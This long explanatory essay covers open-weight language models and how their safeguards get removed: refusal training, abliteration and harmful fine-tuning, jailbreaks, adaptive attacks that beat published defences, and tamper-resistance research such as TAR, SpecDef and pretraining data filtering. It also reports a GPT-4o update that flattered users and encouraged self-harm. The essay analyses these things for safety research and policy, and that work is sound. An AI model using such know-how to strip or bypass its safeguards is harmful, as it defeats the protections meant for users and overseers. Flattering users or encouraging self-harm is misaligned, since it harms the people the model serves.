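# Whether the contest between AI safeguards and their removal will keep escalating, and what open-weight models need beyond technical defences

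## Open-weight models, local use and the safeguards inside a model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone may download, run and change. Weights are the numbers a model learned in training, and they determine how it responds to input. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI have all published weights for language models, the kind of model behind chatbots. People run their copies on anything from laptops to rented servers in data centres.

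Developers usually train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests before they publish it. Anyone who has the weights can then train the refusals away without the developer's permission or knowledge. Researchers are looking for safeguards that would survive this further training. How far they can succeed is an open question in AI policy, as is what developers, hosting sites, governments and the likely targets of misuse should do about the misuse that safeguards can't prevent. Much of the answer depends on where a model's safeguards are located.

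### How a model learns to refuse

A language model is a network of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. Training sets the weights, mostly in two stages. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed, describes both stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the network predicts badly. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The result is a "base model", which has learned a great deal about language and the world but mostly continues whatever text it receives.

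Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. A developer might fine-tune a general model on radiological images so that it reads scans better, or on conversations so that it answers questions. Refusal training is fine-tuning meant to teach a model to decline harmful requests.

Suppose someone types, "Write me a doctor's note saying I had flu on Monday, so my boss doesn't dock my pay." A base model has processed plenty of doctors' notes and may well produce one. It may also continue the complaint about the boss, since that is another plausible continuation of the text. To change this behaviour, the developer trains the model on sample requests paired with good replies, and asks people to rate alternative answers. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights to make highly rated answers more likely. Developers also train the model on disguised versions of the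 request, such as one claiming the note is for a school play. Afterwards the model replies that it can't forge a medical note and offers to draft an honest email to the boss instead.

This process does not delete what the model learned about doctors' notes, and the model will still explain what a sick note normally contains if asked. That knowledge came from the expensive stage of training, while the refusal came from a much cheaper later stage. Someone who downloads the weights gets the knowledge for free and only has to undo the later stage to remove the refusal.

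### Capability and disposition

A model's capability is what it can do, and its disposition is how it tends to respond to a given kind of request. The model in the example has the capability to write a convincing sick note and a disposition not to. Refusal training acts on disposition, while pretraining data filtering acts on capability by leaving dangerous material out of the data a model first learns from.

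Further training or direct changes to the weights can undo refusal training while leaving most of the model's capability intact. This is called safeguard removal, dealignment, uncensoring or abliteration. It has become cheap, and one skilled person can do it and share the result with any number of people who couldn't do it themselves. Fine-tuning a model on ordinary data for an ordinary purpose can also weaken its refusals by accident.

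A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards without changing its weights. Jailbreaks work even on models that people can reach only through a company's website. The company can study these jailbreaks and respond, but it has nothing to study when someone changes a model's weights on their own machine.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, argue that assessors can judge a hosted model by how it behaves as its provider runs it, with refusal training and monitoring in place, but should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of it after further training. The framework is the joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open-weight models and would therefore have to meet this demanding standard itself. Tse and colleagues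 also point to evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with safeguards and the same model without them widens as models get larger. One would expect this if refusals hold back whatever the model has learned, since a larger model has generally learned more.

### Safeguards inside the weights and around a hosted model

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from helping with harm. Bengio and colleagues distinguish safeguards "baked into the model parameters" from external ones, which the operator applies while the model runs.

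When someone sends the sick-note request to a hosted service, they use an account, and for sensitive uses the company may have checked their identity. A filter checks the request before it reaches the model and may block it. If the request gets through, the model answers or refuses, and another filter checks its response. The company keeps logs and uses software to search them for patterns, such as one account asking for forty sick notes in the names of forty different doctors. If something looks wrong, the company can suspend the account, change the filters for every customer at once, or take the model offline.

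People who download an open-weight model get only the model, without the rest of that machinery. Tse and colleagues note that the measures developers of closed models rely on when risk rises (identity checks on users, restrictions on inputs and outputs, oversight of where and how customers deploy the model) all require control of the interface between user and model. Once the weights are out, they write, safety training is the only mitigation that continues to apply. This is a little too strong by their own account, since elsewhere in the framework they describe data filtering as one of the most durable defences available. Filtering keeps material out of pretraining, so its effect remains after the model is downloaded.

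| Safeguard | Where it sits | What happens after a download |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data filtering | Inside the weights | It stays, though a user can hand the model the missing information |
| Refusal training | Inside the weights | It stays until someone changes the weights |
| Input and output filters | Around the model | They vanish unless the user chooses to run some |
| Account and identity checks | Around the model | They vanish |
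| Logging and monitoring | Around the model | They vanish; the developer sees nothing |
| Labels that the provider adds to AI-generated content | Around the model | They vanish |
| Fixes and updates | Around the model, or in a new version of the weights | They reach only the users who install them |
| Suspension and withdrawal | Around the model | They do nothing to existing copies |

A local model is an open-weight model running on hardware the user controls, with no outside operator. Many people instead use open-weight models through an inference provider, a company that runs models on its own servers and sells access to them. The provider can choose to restore all the external safeguards in the table, or none. The table describes local use, where only the user could install a filter on their own use of the model.

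How many people can run a model locally depends on its size. In November 2026 the programmer Simon Willison had a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 27 billion weights working on a laptop. Serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and expertise, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk of misuse at the very frontier to be concentrated among well-resourced groups. Others can still benefit from those groups' work, because a well-resourced group can release a version without safeguards or sell access to one.

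Closed models can also lose their safeguards. Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which can override its guardrails. External safeguards also stop protecting a closed model if someone steals its weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they report research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers.

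### The access order of June 2026

A company that operates its own model can set different safeguards for different users. On June 9, 2026, the US company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Fable 5, the public version, had guardrails against certain queries, including some about cybersecurity and biology, and that the company's chatbot passed those queries to a different model. Mythos 5, available to a restricted set of users, lacked some of the safeguards. The two versions had the same underlying capabilities, although the article's headline suggests that the public one had no cyber capabilities.

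Three days later, Anthropic received an export control directive from the US government to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed it came from the Commerce Department.

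The worry was about a jailbreak, after Amazon warned the government that Fable's safeguards could be bypassed, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Anthropic thought the reaction was out of proportion because the technique it had reviewed found a few minor software flaws that were already known, and other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that probably no provider can currently make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. Testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable's safeguards without finding a method that unlocked them broadly, but Anthropic still expected someone to find one eventually. It therefore layered its defences by trying to make jailbreaks narrow or expensive, watching for those that worked, and keeping customer data for 30 days to study them.

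The government restored access in steps, first letting Anthropic supply Mythos to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies in late June, according to Bove (2026) in Fortune, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on June 30. Fable began to return on July 1, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a program that recognises and blocks that behaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

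Whether or not the order was foolish, much of this depended on a single company running the model. Anthropic could turn it off within hours, restore access for a hundred chosen organisations, and add a new filter for everyone else.

If Anthropic had published the weights on June 9, the government could still have sent the same letter on June 12, but the copies already downloaded would have kept working. Running any new classifier would have been optional, and mainly people with no intention of misusing the model would have wanted to. The nearest thing to a recall is for hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub to take the files down. Bengio and colleagues regard that as a significant barrier to many casual misusers, but motivated people can still find copies that others have saved or posted elsewhere.

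A developer can therefore open a closed model at any time but cannot reverse the release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that managing misuse of open-weight models is a shared international interest, because release is irreversible, safeguards are easy to remove and models spread across borders.

### Why people want the weights

The same episode helps to explain the demand for open weights. Anthropic's customers lost a product in one evening because of a dispute they had no part in. An organisation running its own copy of a model does not face that risk. Independence from suppliers is a central theme of Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter that Amazon, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and many other companies also signed. The signatories argue that customers with open weights are not tied to one provider,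 keep control of their data, and need not pay frontier-model prices for routine tasks. Many of them sell chips, cloud services or software for running such models, so the letter is partly a sales pitch, but its points about price and control still hold.

Privacy is the most obvious benefit of local use. A hospital or law firm that runs a model on its own machines sends no confidential text to anyone. NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the US Commerce Department, recognised this advantage in its 2024 report on open models. This privacy depends on having no outside operator, so it is incompatible with monitoring through an operator's logs and filters.

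Researchers want a model's weights because they cannot answer some questions about it from the outside. Interpretability research, which tries to establish what a network is computing, often needs the weights, as do independent checks of developers' safety claims. Communities that large companies neglect can also fine-tune an open model for their own language, at a tiny fraction of the cost of building one.

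The companies behind the July letter go further and argue that openness itself improves safety, because more people can find flaws and defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. They also concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

Whether the benefits outweigh that loss of control depends on the model. Tse and colleagues cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026* for the view that they may, but omit that Bengio and colleagues, in the report, were discussing models not capable enough to be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues added that even for those models, the answer depends on how much risk decision-makers are prepared to accept.

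## Whether the contest is an arms race

Writers on open-weight safeguards often describe attackers and defenders who keep outdoing each other. The essay *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, which is about AI and biological weapons, calls the field "largely a cat-and-mouse game" in which new attacks appear as soon as new defences do. This is a fair description of the research literature, but it fits the models people download much less well, because most of them have very little protection to overcome.

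### What an arms race requires

Two sides are in an arms race when each side's advance provokes the other's, and both put in more effort as a result. Rising effort alone is not enough. If two neighbouring countries build more warships only because steel has become cheap, neither is responding to the other. One check is whether each side would have less reason to continue if the other stopped, as it would in an arms race.

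A contest over safeguards that looks like an arms race may instead be one-sided, with people repeatedly removing safeguards and developers barely trying to stop them.

The contest may also settle, with everyone knowing roughly how much protection a safeguard gives, as with safes. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei et al., 2024) points out that a TL-15 rating certifies that a safe will hold out for 15 minutes against an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. Buyers know the safe can eventually be broken into, and can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

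The contest may instead be over how much it costs to remove safeguards. In that case, advances unrelated to safeguards, such as better chips and training methods, make removal cheaper, and developers have to keep improving their safeguards just to keep removal as expensive as it was.

The remedy depends on which of these is happening. If developers are failing to defend their models, they could start by using existing defences. If the contest is a race in costs, even a good defence mainly delays the removal of safeguards.

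### The exchange among researchers, 2023 to 2026

The main moves in the research literature run roughly as follows.

- 2023: Research groups begin to show that a small amount of further training undoes refusals. Refusal training is the industry's standard safeguard at this point, as Qi and colleagues recount.
- 2024: Rosati and colleagues publish RepNoise, which trains a model so that its internal representations of harmful material turn into noise. They report that the model still refuses more than 90% of harmful questions after further training on up to 10,000 harmful examples. The same year, Arditi and colleagues find that a small part of a model's internal machinery governs whether it refuses. Hobbyists turn the finding into abliteration.
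- August 2024: Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduce TAR, which rehearses attacks while the model is training. They test it against as many as 26 simulated adversaries and conclude that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem on which progress can be made".
- December 2024: Qi and colleagues retest RepNoise and TAR, and small changes to the tests are enough to make both fail. For RepNoise, they rerun the original test with the original code and only let chance vary from one run to the next, which the first version had not done.
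- 2025: The team behind a project called Deep Ignorance filters material about biological weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The result withstands far more retraining than earlier defences. The team also finds that the model can still use such material when someone supplies it in a prompt, as The Counterfactual's *The Open-Weight Problem* explains.
- 2026: Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TAMPERBENCH*, try nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had hardened. For every model, at least one attack brings back harmful answers and leaves general ability mostly intact.
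- August 2026: Russinovich (2026), in *Fool's Gold*, stops trying to protect refusals. He trains models to give plausible but wrong answers once someone has removed the refusals, and finds that an attacker who asks many times can still recover some correct ones.

Attackers and defenders clearly react to one another. After abliteration spread, several groups looked for ways to make refusal harder to find or remove. One group planted a false signal in the model so that abliteration would remove that signal and leave refusal intact. Russinovich reports that attackers who accounted for the false signal got their success rate back up to about 65%.

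Effort has also grown. Hossain and colleagues refer to dozens of defences from the past several years, and in their own tests they tried 40 variations of each attack on each model.

So the research literature meets both conditions, but many of the same people are on both sides. Stephen Casper of MIT worked on the data filtering research, which he describes in his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), and also worked on TamperBench. Peter Henderson of Princeton helped to propose an early durable safeguard in 2023 and then helped to break two later ones in 2024. They want the defences to work and attack them to find out whether they do, so most of this exchange is a form of peer review.

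### Why defences fail when someone else tests them

Designers often report that their defences resist thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), the best of these defences last several hundred steps when other people test them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* repeats the lower figure.

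Something similar happened earlier in research on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misclassify them. Researchers repeatedly broke defences published at leading conferences, using variants of simple attacks they already knew. In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner explained one reason in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. The usual attack algorithm follows a mathematical signal from the model towards an input that will fool it. Some defences spoiled that signal without making the model much harder to fool, so they did well in tests until someone wrote an attack that worked without the signal.

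Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, found the same weakness in language models. They tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model will read). Most of the defences' designers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, more than 90% succeeded against most of the 12. Against one defence, the success rate was 2% for a fixed set of attacks and 96% for the adapted ones. They also ran a competition with more than 500 participants. On a selection of defences, the participants between them succeeded every time, compared with 69% of the time for automated search.

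Testing a defence against a fixed set of old attacks therefore shows very little about it. Testers should know how the defence works and try hard to break it. Even then, as Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". Qi and colleagues found much the same with open-weight models, and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both studies.

I would not take the comparison further than that lesson about testing, and neither the history nor the newer results support a forecast.

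The attackers in Nasr and colleagues' study used prompts and did not change the weights. They deliberately used large computing budgets, because the study tested whether a defence could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. For open-weight safeguards, the effort required is almost the only question. Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any safeguard, and that a defence can at most make the work onerous. Research on adversarial examples also had some success. Models became meaningfully more robust when researchers generated fresh attacks throughout training, although only against the kinds of attack used in training.

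### One side moves once

The developer of an open-weight model cannot change the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can spend years trying to remove them, using methods that did not exist when the model was released. An attacker loses little from a failed attempt and needs to succeed only once.

Attackers also choose the method. Most research on tamper resistance has focused on harmful fine-tuning, but *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that people who run a model themselves may not need to change its weights. They can manipulate its prompts or internal representations, which takes far fewer resources. A safeguard that resists retraining well may do nothing to stop these attacks.

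A company that hosts its model can respond to problems found after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this rollback with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with more than 3 million downloads a month, which the company cannot recall. After the jailbreak of June 2026, Anthropic was also able to respond, and had a new classifier ready within three weeks.

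The contest over hosted models is closer to an arms race than the one over open weights, because each side can react to the other. Someone finds a jailbreak, the company sees it and blocks it, and people look for another.

Publishing the weights also rules out whole types of defence. Hossain and colleagues sort defences into those applied before release, those applied while a customer is fine-tuning the model, and those applied afterwards as a repair. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can use all three. For open weights, only the defences that the developer builds in before release are left, because nobody can enforce the others.

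Developers can try new safeguards on their next model. They can also give a model to a limited group first and fix what goes wrong before they publish the weights. But they can't add safeguards to a model they have already published. Russinovich's defence fails if an unprotected copy of the same model is public, and data filtering has to happen before pretraining. Any dangerous knowledge in an old model stays as dangerous as it was at release, even though the model becomes less attractive as better ones come out.

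### Who is taking part

This assumes that developers are trying to make safeguards last, and many are not visibly trying. Casper and colleagues found that the technical reports for most frontier open-weight models include no tampering tests. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it against hostile fine-tuning before release. The five hardened models in TamperBench were all researchers' variants of a single Llama model with 8 billion weights. According to Russinovich, public versions without refusals appear within days of the release of essentially every popular model.

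The people who make these versions seem to respond to the release of new models, whatever safeguards those models have. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), a study of modified models on Hugging Face, found that growth jumped after major open-weight releases, such as Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, and slowed when fewer notable models were coming out. Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the downloads the study could track, and most of the providers appeared to be individuals or small teams. They seem to convert each new model routinely as it arrives, and most would carry on even if researchers stopped working on tamper resistance.

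The one hint of a reaction is that Microsoft's Phi models fell from 3.5% of modified models to 1.4% after March 2025, although Microsoft kept releasing new versions. The study suggests that Phi's safeguards may be harder to remove. If that is right, people moved to easier models instead of working harder on Phi. Alternatively, fewer people may have wanted Phi in the first place.

Safeguards on hosted models may provoke more of a response. *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型*, a Chinese-language news report published by 商傳媒 in September 2026, described a start-up that offers models without most of the usual refusals, though they still won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm. The start-up had built its latest model on an open-weight one that Z.AI released the month before, and was evidently targeting developers who found the safeguards on models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious.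 Anthropic's safeguards therefore seem to have helped create a market for removing the safeguards on Z.AI's model.

That means some commercial money funds removal, but each removal has been taking less effort. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR report from May 2026, the head of an AI security company says that removing safeguards used to be a job for a senior data scientist and that now anyone with a cheap laptop can do it. In an arms race, one would expect each removal to take more work as defences improved.

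The evidence for a race in costs is better. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* sets the whole AI industry, which is making training cheaper, against a handful of safety teams, academics and nonprofits trying to make it more expensive to remove safeguards. The essay acknowledges that it has no formal estimate of the difference in spending, but the industry almost certainly spends more. The industry wants cheaper training for its own purposes, and cheaper removal of safeguards is a side effect.

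### Counting the modified models

The number of modified models has grown, and people often cite this as evidence of escalation, but the published counts measure different things. The most careful count is in *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), which used an AI model to sort 17,727 search results and discarded about 30% as irrelevant. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, gives a figure for July 2026 based on the labels that uploaders choose. All the counts below are of material on Hugging Face.

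| Date | Count | What it includes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About 600 | Models listed as abliterated, so one removal method only | Michigan Public |
| September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories matching a long list of terms, including some for role-play, with repackaged copies | *Uncensored AI in the Wild* |
| November 2025 | About 7,000 | Models that come up in searches for two words | Casper |
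| May 2026 | Over 6,000 | Models listed as abliterated, as in 2024 | Michigan Public |
| July 2026 | Over 6,500 | Models with any of several labels | Stokel-Walker |
| September 2026 (publication) | 12,360 | 3,471 original modified models, 8,164 compressed copies, 547 merged models and 178 datasets | *Uncensored Open-weight Models* |

Only the two figures from Michigan Public are directly comparable, and they show a roughly tenfold increase for one method. The counts fell from 8,608 to about 7,000 and then to just over 6,000 because the searches were narrower, not because modified models were disappearing.

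Most repositories in the September 2026 count also did not represent a new act of removal. Two thirds were compressed copies, which people make so that a model will run on a smaller machine, and only 28% were original modified models. The counts don't measure how many people use the models. The 8,608 repositories in the 2025 study had about 43 million recorded downloads in total, not much more than a single popular Qwen model had.

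The security company ThreatDown counted 75 new models without guardrails on Hugging Face in July 2025 and 822 in April 2026, the peak month. This fits the mid-2025 slowdown that *Uncensored AI in the Wild* reported, followed by a surge as removal tools became easier to use. The figures don't show that better defences caused the surge.

### How the escalation could end

Defenders could stop trying to prevent the removal of safeguards. Russinovich has already given up on keeping refusals in place, though he still tries to make the model's answers less useful to an attacker. A developer could go further by treating the weights as indefensible and putting its effort into other kinds of protection. It would probably still train the model to refuse, since refusals work on everyone who uses the model as released.

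Removing a model's safeguards could become too expensive to be worthwhile. The cost of training limits this deterrent, because nobody would pay more to remove safeguards than to train an equivalent model from scratch, and training is getting cheaper. Developers would also have to act together. If one published an equally capable model with weak safeguards, people would use that one.

Removal could also become unnecessary if developers release models without refusals. Some already publish base models without refusal training, although these are awkward to use as assistants. According to the report on the start-up, no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, so a developer who thinks refusals drive customers away is free to leave them out.

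A less drastic version would be to reduce refusals of harmless requests, a common complaint. That would remove some of the demand for modified models, but people who want help with something harmful would still have a reason to remove the remaining refusals and the tools to do it.

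## What it means for a safeguard to resist tampering

Tamper resistance is the amount of effort a safeguard withstands from someone who can change the model's weights. It is a matter of degree, because enough further training will undo any safeguard in the weights. A developer's claim that a model is tamper-resistant can therefore be checked only if it states how much effort the safeguard withstands and from what kind of attacker, just as a safe might be rated to hold out for 15 minutes against a particular kind of burglar.

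### Stating the effort

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, the 2024 paper that introduced TAR, Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who has the model's weights and can fine-tune them for 1,000 to 5,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using one batch of examples. They exclude attackers who could spend a significant fraction of what the model cost to train, because those attackers could build their own model without safeguards.

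They also measure both how safe the model is after the attack and how capable it was before. A developer could get excellent resistance by overwriting the weights with random numbers, but the model would be useless.

Researchers usually measure tamper resistance by the number of training steps needed to remove a safeguard. Refusal training fails within a few steps, according to *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*. Steps are a rough unit because batches vary in size. Some researchers count tokens (the word fragments a model reads) or computing power instead, and Casper and colleagues complain that the results are hard to compare. Thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars.

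Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give a more exact definition. In slightly simplified form, the resistance of a model with released weights θ to one particular attack A is

$$\tau(\theta; A) = \min\{\,t : \mathbb{E}[L(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\,\}$$

Here θ_t is the model's weights after t steps of the attack, and L(θ_t) measures how badly the model still does at the forbidden task. ε is the threshold at which the model does the task well enough for the attacker. 𝔼 is an average over the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples. So τ is the number of steps the attacker needs. The model's resistance to a whole family of attacks is the smallest τ of any attack in the family.

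A safeguard's resistance to tampering should be measured by the quickest attack that removes it. An average over many attacks overstates that resistance, because an attacker who finds one quick method has no reason to use the slow ones.

Qi and colleagues separate two problems that people often confuse: whether an ordinary user will remove a safeguard by accident, which concerns typical cases, and whether a determined adversary can remove it, which concerns the worst case. A safeguard can hold up well against accidental removal and still be nearly worthless against a determined adversary, and most of the concern about misuse is about such adversaries.

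### Training against simulated attacks

One way to make a safeguard last is to attack the model during training and adjust it until the attacks stop working. TAR is the best-known example. It starts with a model that already has a safeguard, though this first safeguard does not need to resist tampering. For dangerous knowledge, the first safeguard is a form of unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget something. It pushes the model's internal representations of the dangerous material towards random values. TAR then repeats four steps.

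1. Take the current weights and attack them with a short run of fine-tuning, drawn at random from a set of simulated attacks.
2. Measure how much of the dangerous knowledge the attacked model has recovered.
3. Adjust the original weights so that the same attack would have recovered less.
4. As part of the same adjustment, penalise changes in how the model handles ordinary text.

This makes it a two-level problem. At the inner level a simulated attacker trains the model to get the knowledge back, and at the outer level the defender trains it so that the attacker does badly. The defender is looking for the weights that solve

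$$\min_{\theta}\; \lambda_{\text{TR}}\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta); D_{\text{TR}})\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta; D_{\text{retain}})$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the set of weights the defender can adjust.
- 𝒜_train is the set of simulated attacks, and attack(θ) is the weights after one of them has run.
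- 𝔼 is the average over attacks drawn from that set.
- D_TR is a collection of text on the dangerous subject.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss, which is low when the attacked model still does badly on that text.
- D_retain is a collection of ordinary text, and L_retain is low when the model handles it as well as before.
- λ_TR and λ_retain set how much each half counts. For dangerous knowledge they were 4 and 1.

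The second half of the formula expands to

$$L_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{retain}}}\big[L_{\text{LM}}(\theta, x) + \lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\theta_{G_0}}(x)\rVert_2^2\big]$$

where x is a piece of ordinary text and L_LM is the usual error in predicting the next token. The last term compares the model's internal activity on that text, h_θ(x), with the activity of the model before TAR training began, whose weights are θ_G₀. The further the two drift apart, the larger the penalty.

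In step 3, TAR approximates the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights, because working out exactly how each original weight affects the outcome of a whole fine-tuning run would take too much computation.

The choice of L_TR was important. An earlier design, from 2023, tried to make the attacker's error as large as possible. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of an attack and then fell again, so the defence barely hindered a patient attacker. They had more success training the model to be uncertain after an attack, spreading its predictions over many possible next tokens. The simulated attacker then failed throughout its run.

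They tested the result on WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about expert knowledge that is related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons but not dangerous in itself. Guessing scores 25%. The percentages below are for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and come from the first version of the paper, which used 28 test attacks.

| Subject | Undefended model | TAR before attack | TAR after attack, on average | Best other method after attack | General knowledge without and with TAR |
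|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 24.0 | 31.3 | 57.2 | 67.3 and 54.9 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 29.2 | 27.6 | 42.3 | 68.2 and 57.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 26.3 | 29.5 | 39.4 | 68.2 and 55.8 |

After the attacks, the TAR model still scored close to random guessing, while models protected by every other method had recovered much of the suppressed knowledge. Training simulated attacks of only 64 steps, but the protection also held against longer ones. In one 1,000-step test, the attacker made no progress after the first 200 steps. However, TAR lowered the model's general knowledge score by 10 to 12 points, which is a lot for a developer to give up when its competitors do not.

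Two of the 28 attacks used a cheaper form of fine-tuning, and both succeeded, which the averages hide. If resistance is the smallest τ in the family, TAR had little of it even in its designers' own tests. This weakness matters because attackers with small budgets would try the cheaper method first. Tamirisa and colleagues reported the failure and expected that future work could easily fix it.

TAR was less effective at preserving refusals. After tampering, jailbreaks worked 63.9% of the time on the TAR model, compared with 72.5% on a model with ordinary refusal training. The TAR model's conversation score also fell from 8.1 to 6.3. The abstract's claim about how much fine-tuning the safeguards can survive was reduced from "thousands of steps" in the 2024 version to "hundreds" in the one published in 2025.

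Researchers are still pursuing this approach. The title of *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the obvious next step, using more and stronger simulated attacks.

### Models that break when someone retrains them

Other safeguards let an attacker retrain the model but aim to leave it useless. Russinovich cites several such designs, from the "self-destructing models" that Peter Henderson and colleagues proposed in 2023 to "self-destructive language models" in 2026.

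Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, built a defence called SpecDef and then worked out why it could not be secure. Rosati had earlier led the work on RepNoise, one of the two defences that Qi and colleagues broke.

Fine-tuning works a little like walking downhill in fog, with height standing for the model's error. On a gentle slope long strides are safe, but in a steep, narrow valley a long stride lands high on the other side. For the best standard method under favourable conditions, the number of steps k needed to reach the bottom is roughly

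$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,d^2}{\epsilon}}$$

where L measures how sharply the ground curves, d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, and ε is how close the attacker needs to get. A defender who wants k to be large can try to increase d or L. Increasing d hasn't worked, because a model that has been through pretraining is already close to most of the things someone might fine-tune it to do. That leaves L.

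SpecDef rewrites the weights so that the model gives practically the same answers, but its training loss changes far more sharply when the weights are adjusted. Fine-tuning steps of normal size then wreck the model, and steps small enough to be safe are too small to make useful progress. On a Llama model with 8 billion weights and OpenAI's gpt-oss with 20 billion, fine-tuning at the stronger settings of the defence typically ruined the model within about 10 to 20 steps. Before any tampering, the protected Llama model scored within about a point of the original on standard tests, so SpecDef avoids the drop in performance that hurt TAR.

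Rosati, Zeng and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the defence can undo it by making the model larger. The extra size needed grows only with the logarithm of the defender's effort, so each thousandfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount. The proof covers the broad class of defences that work by slowing training, under standard assumptions about how the network is built. Security against a capable attacker therefore requires a defence that works in some other way, though slowing training can still guard against accidents.

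Another drawback of SpecDef is that it doesn't distinguish between kinds of training data, so it blocks a hospital or a language community from adapting the model just as it blocks an attacker. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (September 2026) describes the narrower goal of stopping a released model from later learning one chosen ability while keeping its normal usefulness.

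Resistance to retraining does not carry over to other changes to a model. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* tested models with safeguards designed to survive harmful fine-tuning, including one self-destructive safeguard. These models gave many more harmful answers under tampering that involved no training and needed fewer resources.

### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods start with a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues conclude that unlearning tends to hide such knowledge rather than remove it, and mention leading methods that failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep the knowledge out from the start.

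A training set contains hundreds of millions of documents, so the filter had to process most of them with little computing. Its first stage is a list of specialist terms, which a language model compiled from about 24,000 documents on sensitive areas of biology. More than 90% of documents contain too few of these terms to be flagged and go straight into the training data. The rest go to a second stage, a classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents to distinguish sensitive biology from ordinary biology. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used to train the model.

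The researchers then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on filtered or unfiltered versions of the same data. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed every document that the word list caught. This cut about 8% of the main training data, including a good deal of harmless biology. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers trained the filtered models on some of the remaining text a second time, so that every model trained on the same amount.

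A model can score above chance on the biology part of WMDP without knowing the subject. Each question has four options, but O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore made two stricter tests. The first kept only the 868 questions that three other models had failed to guess from the options alone. In the second, the model rated each answer separately, so it could not compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test.

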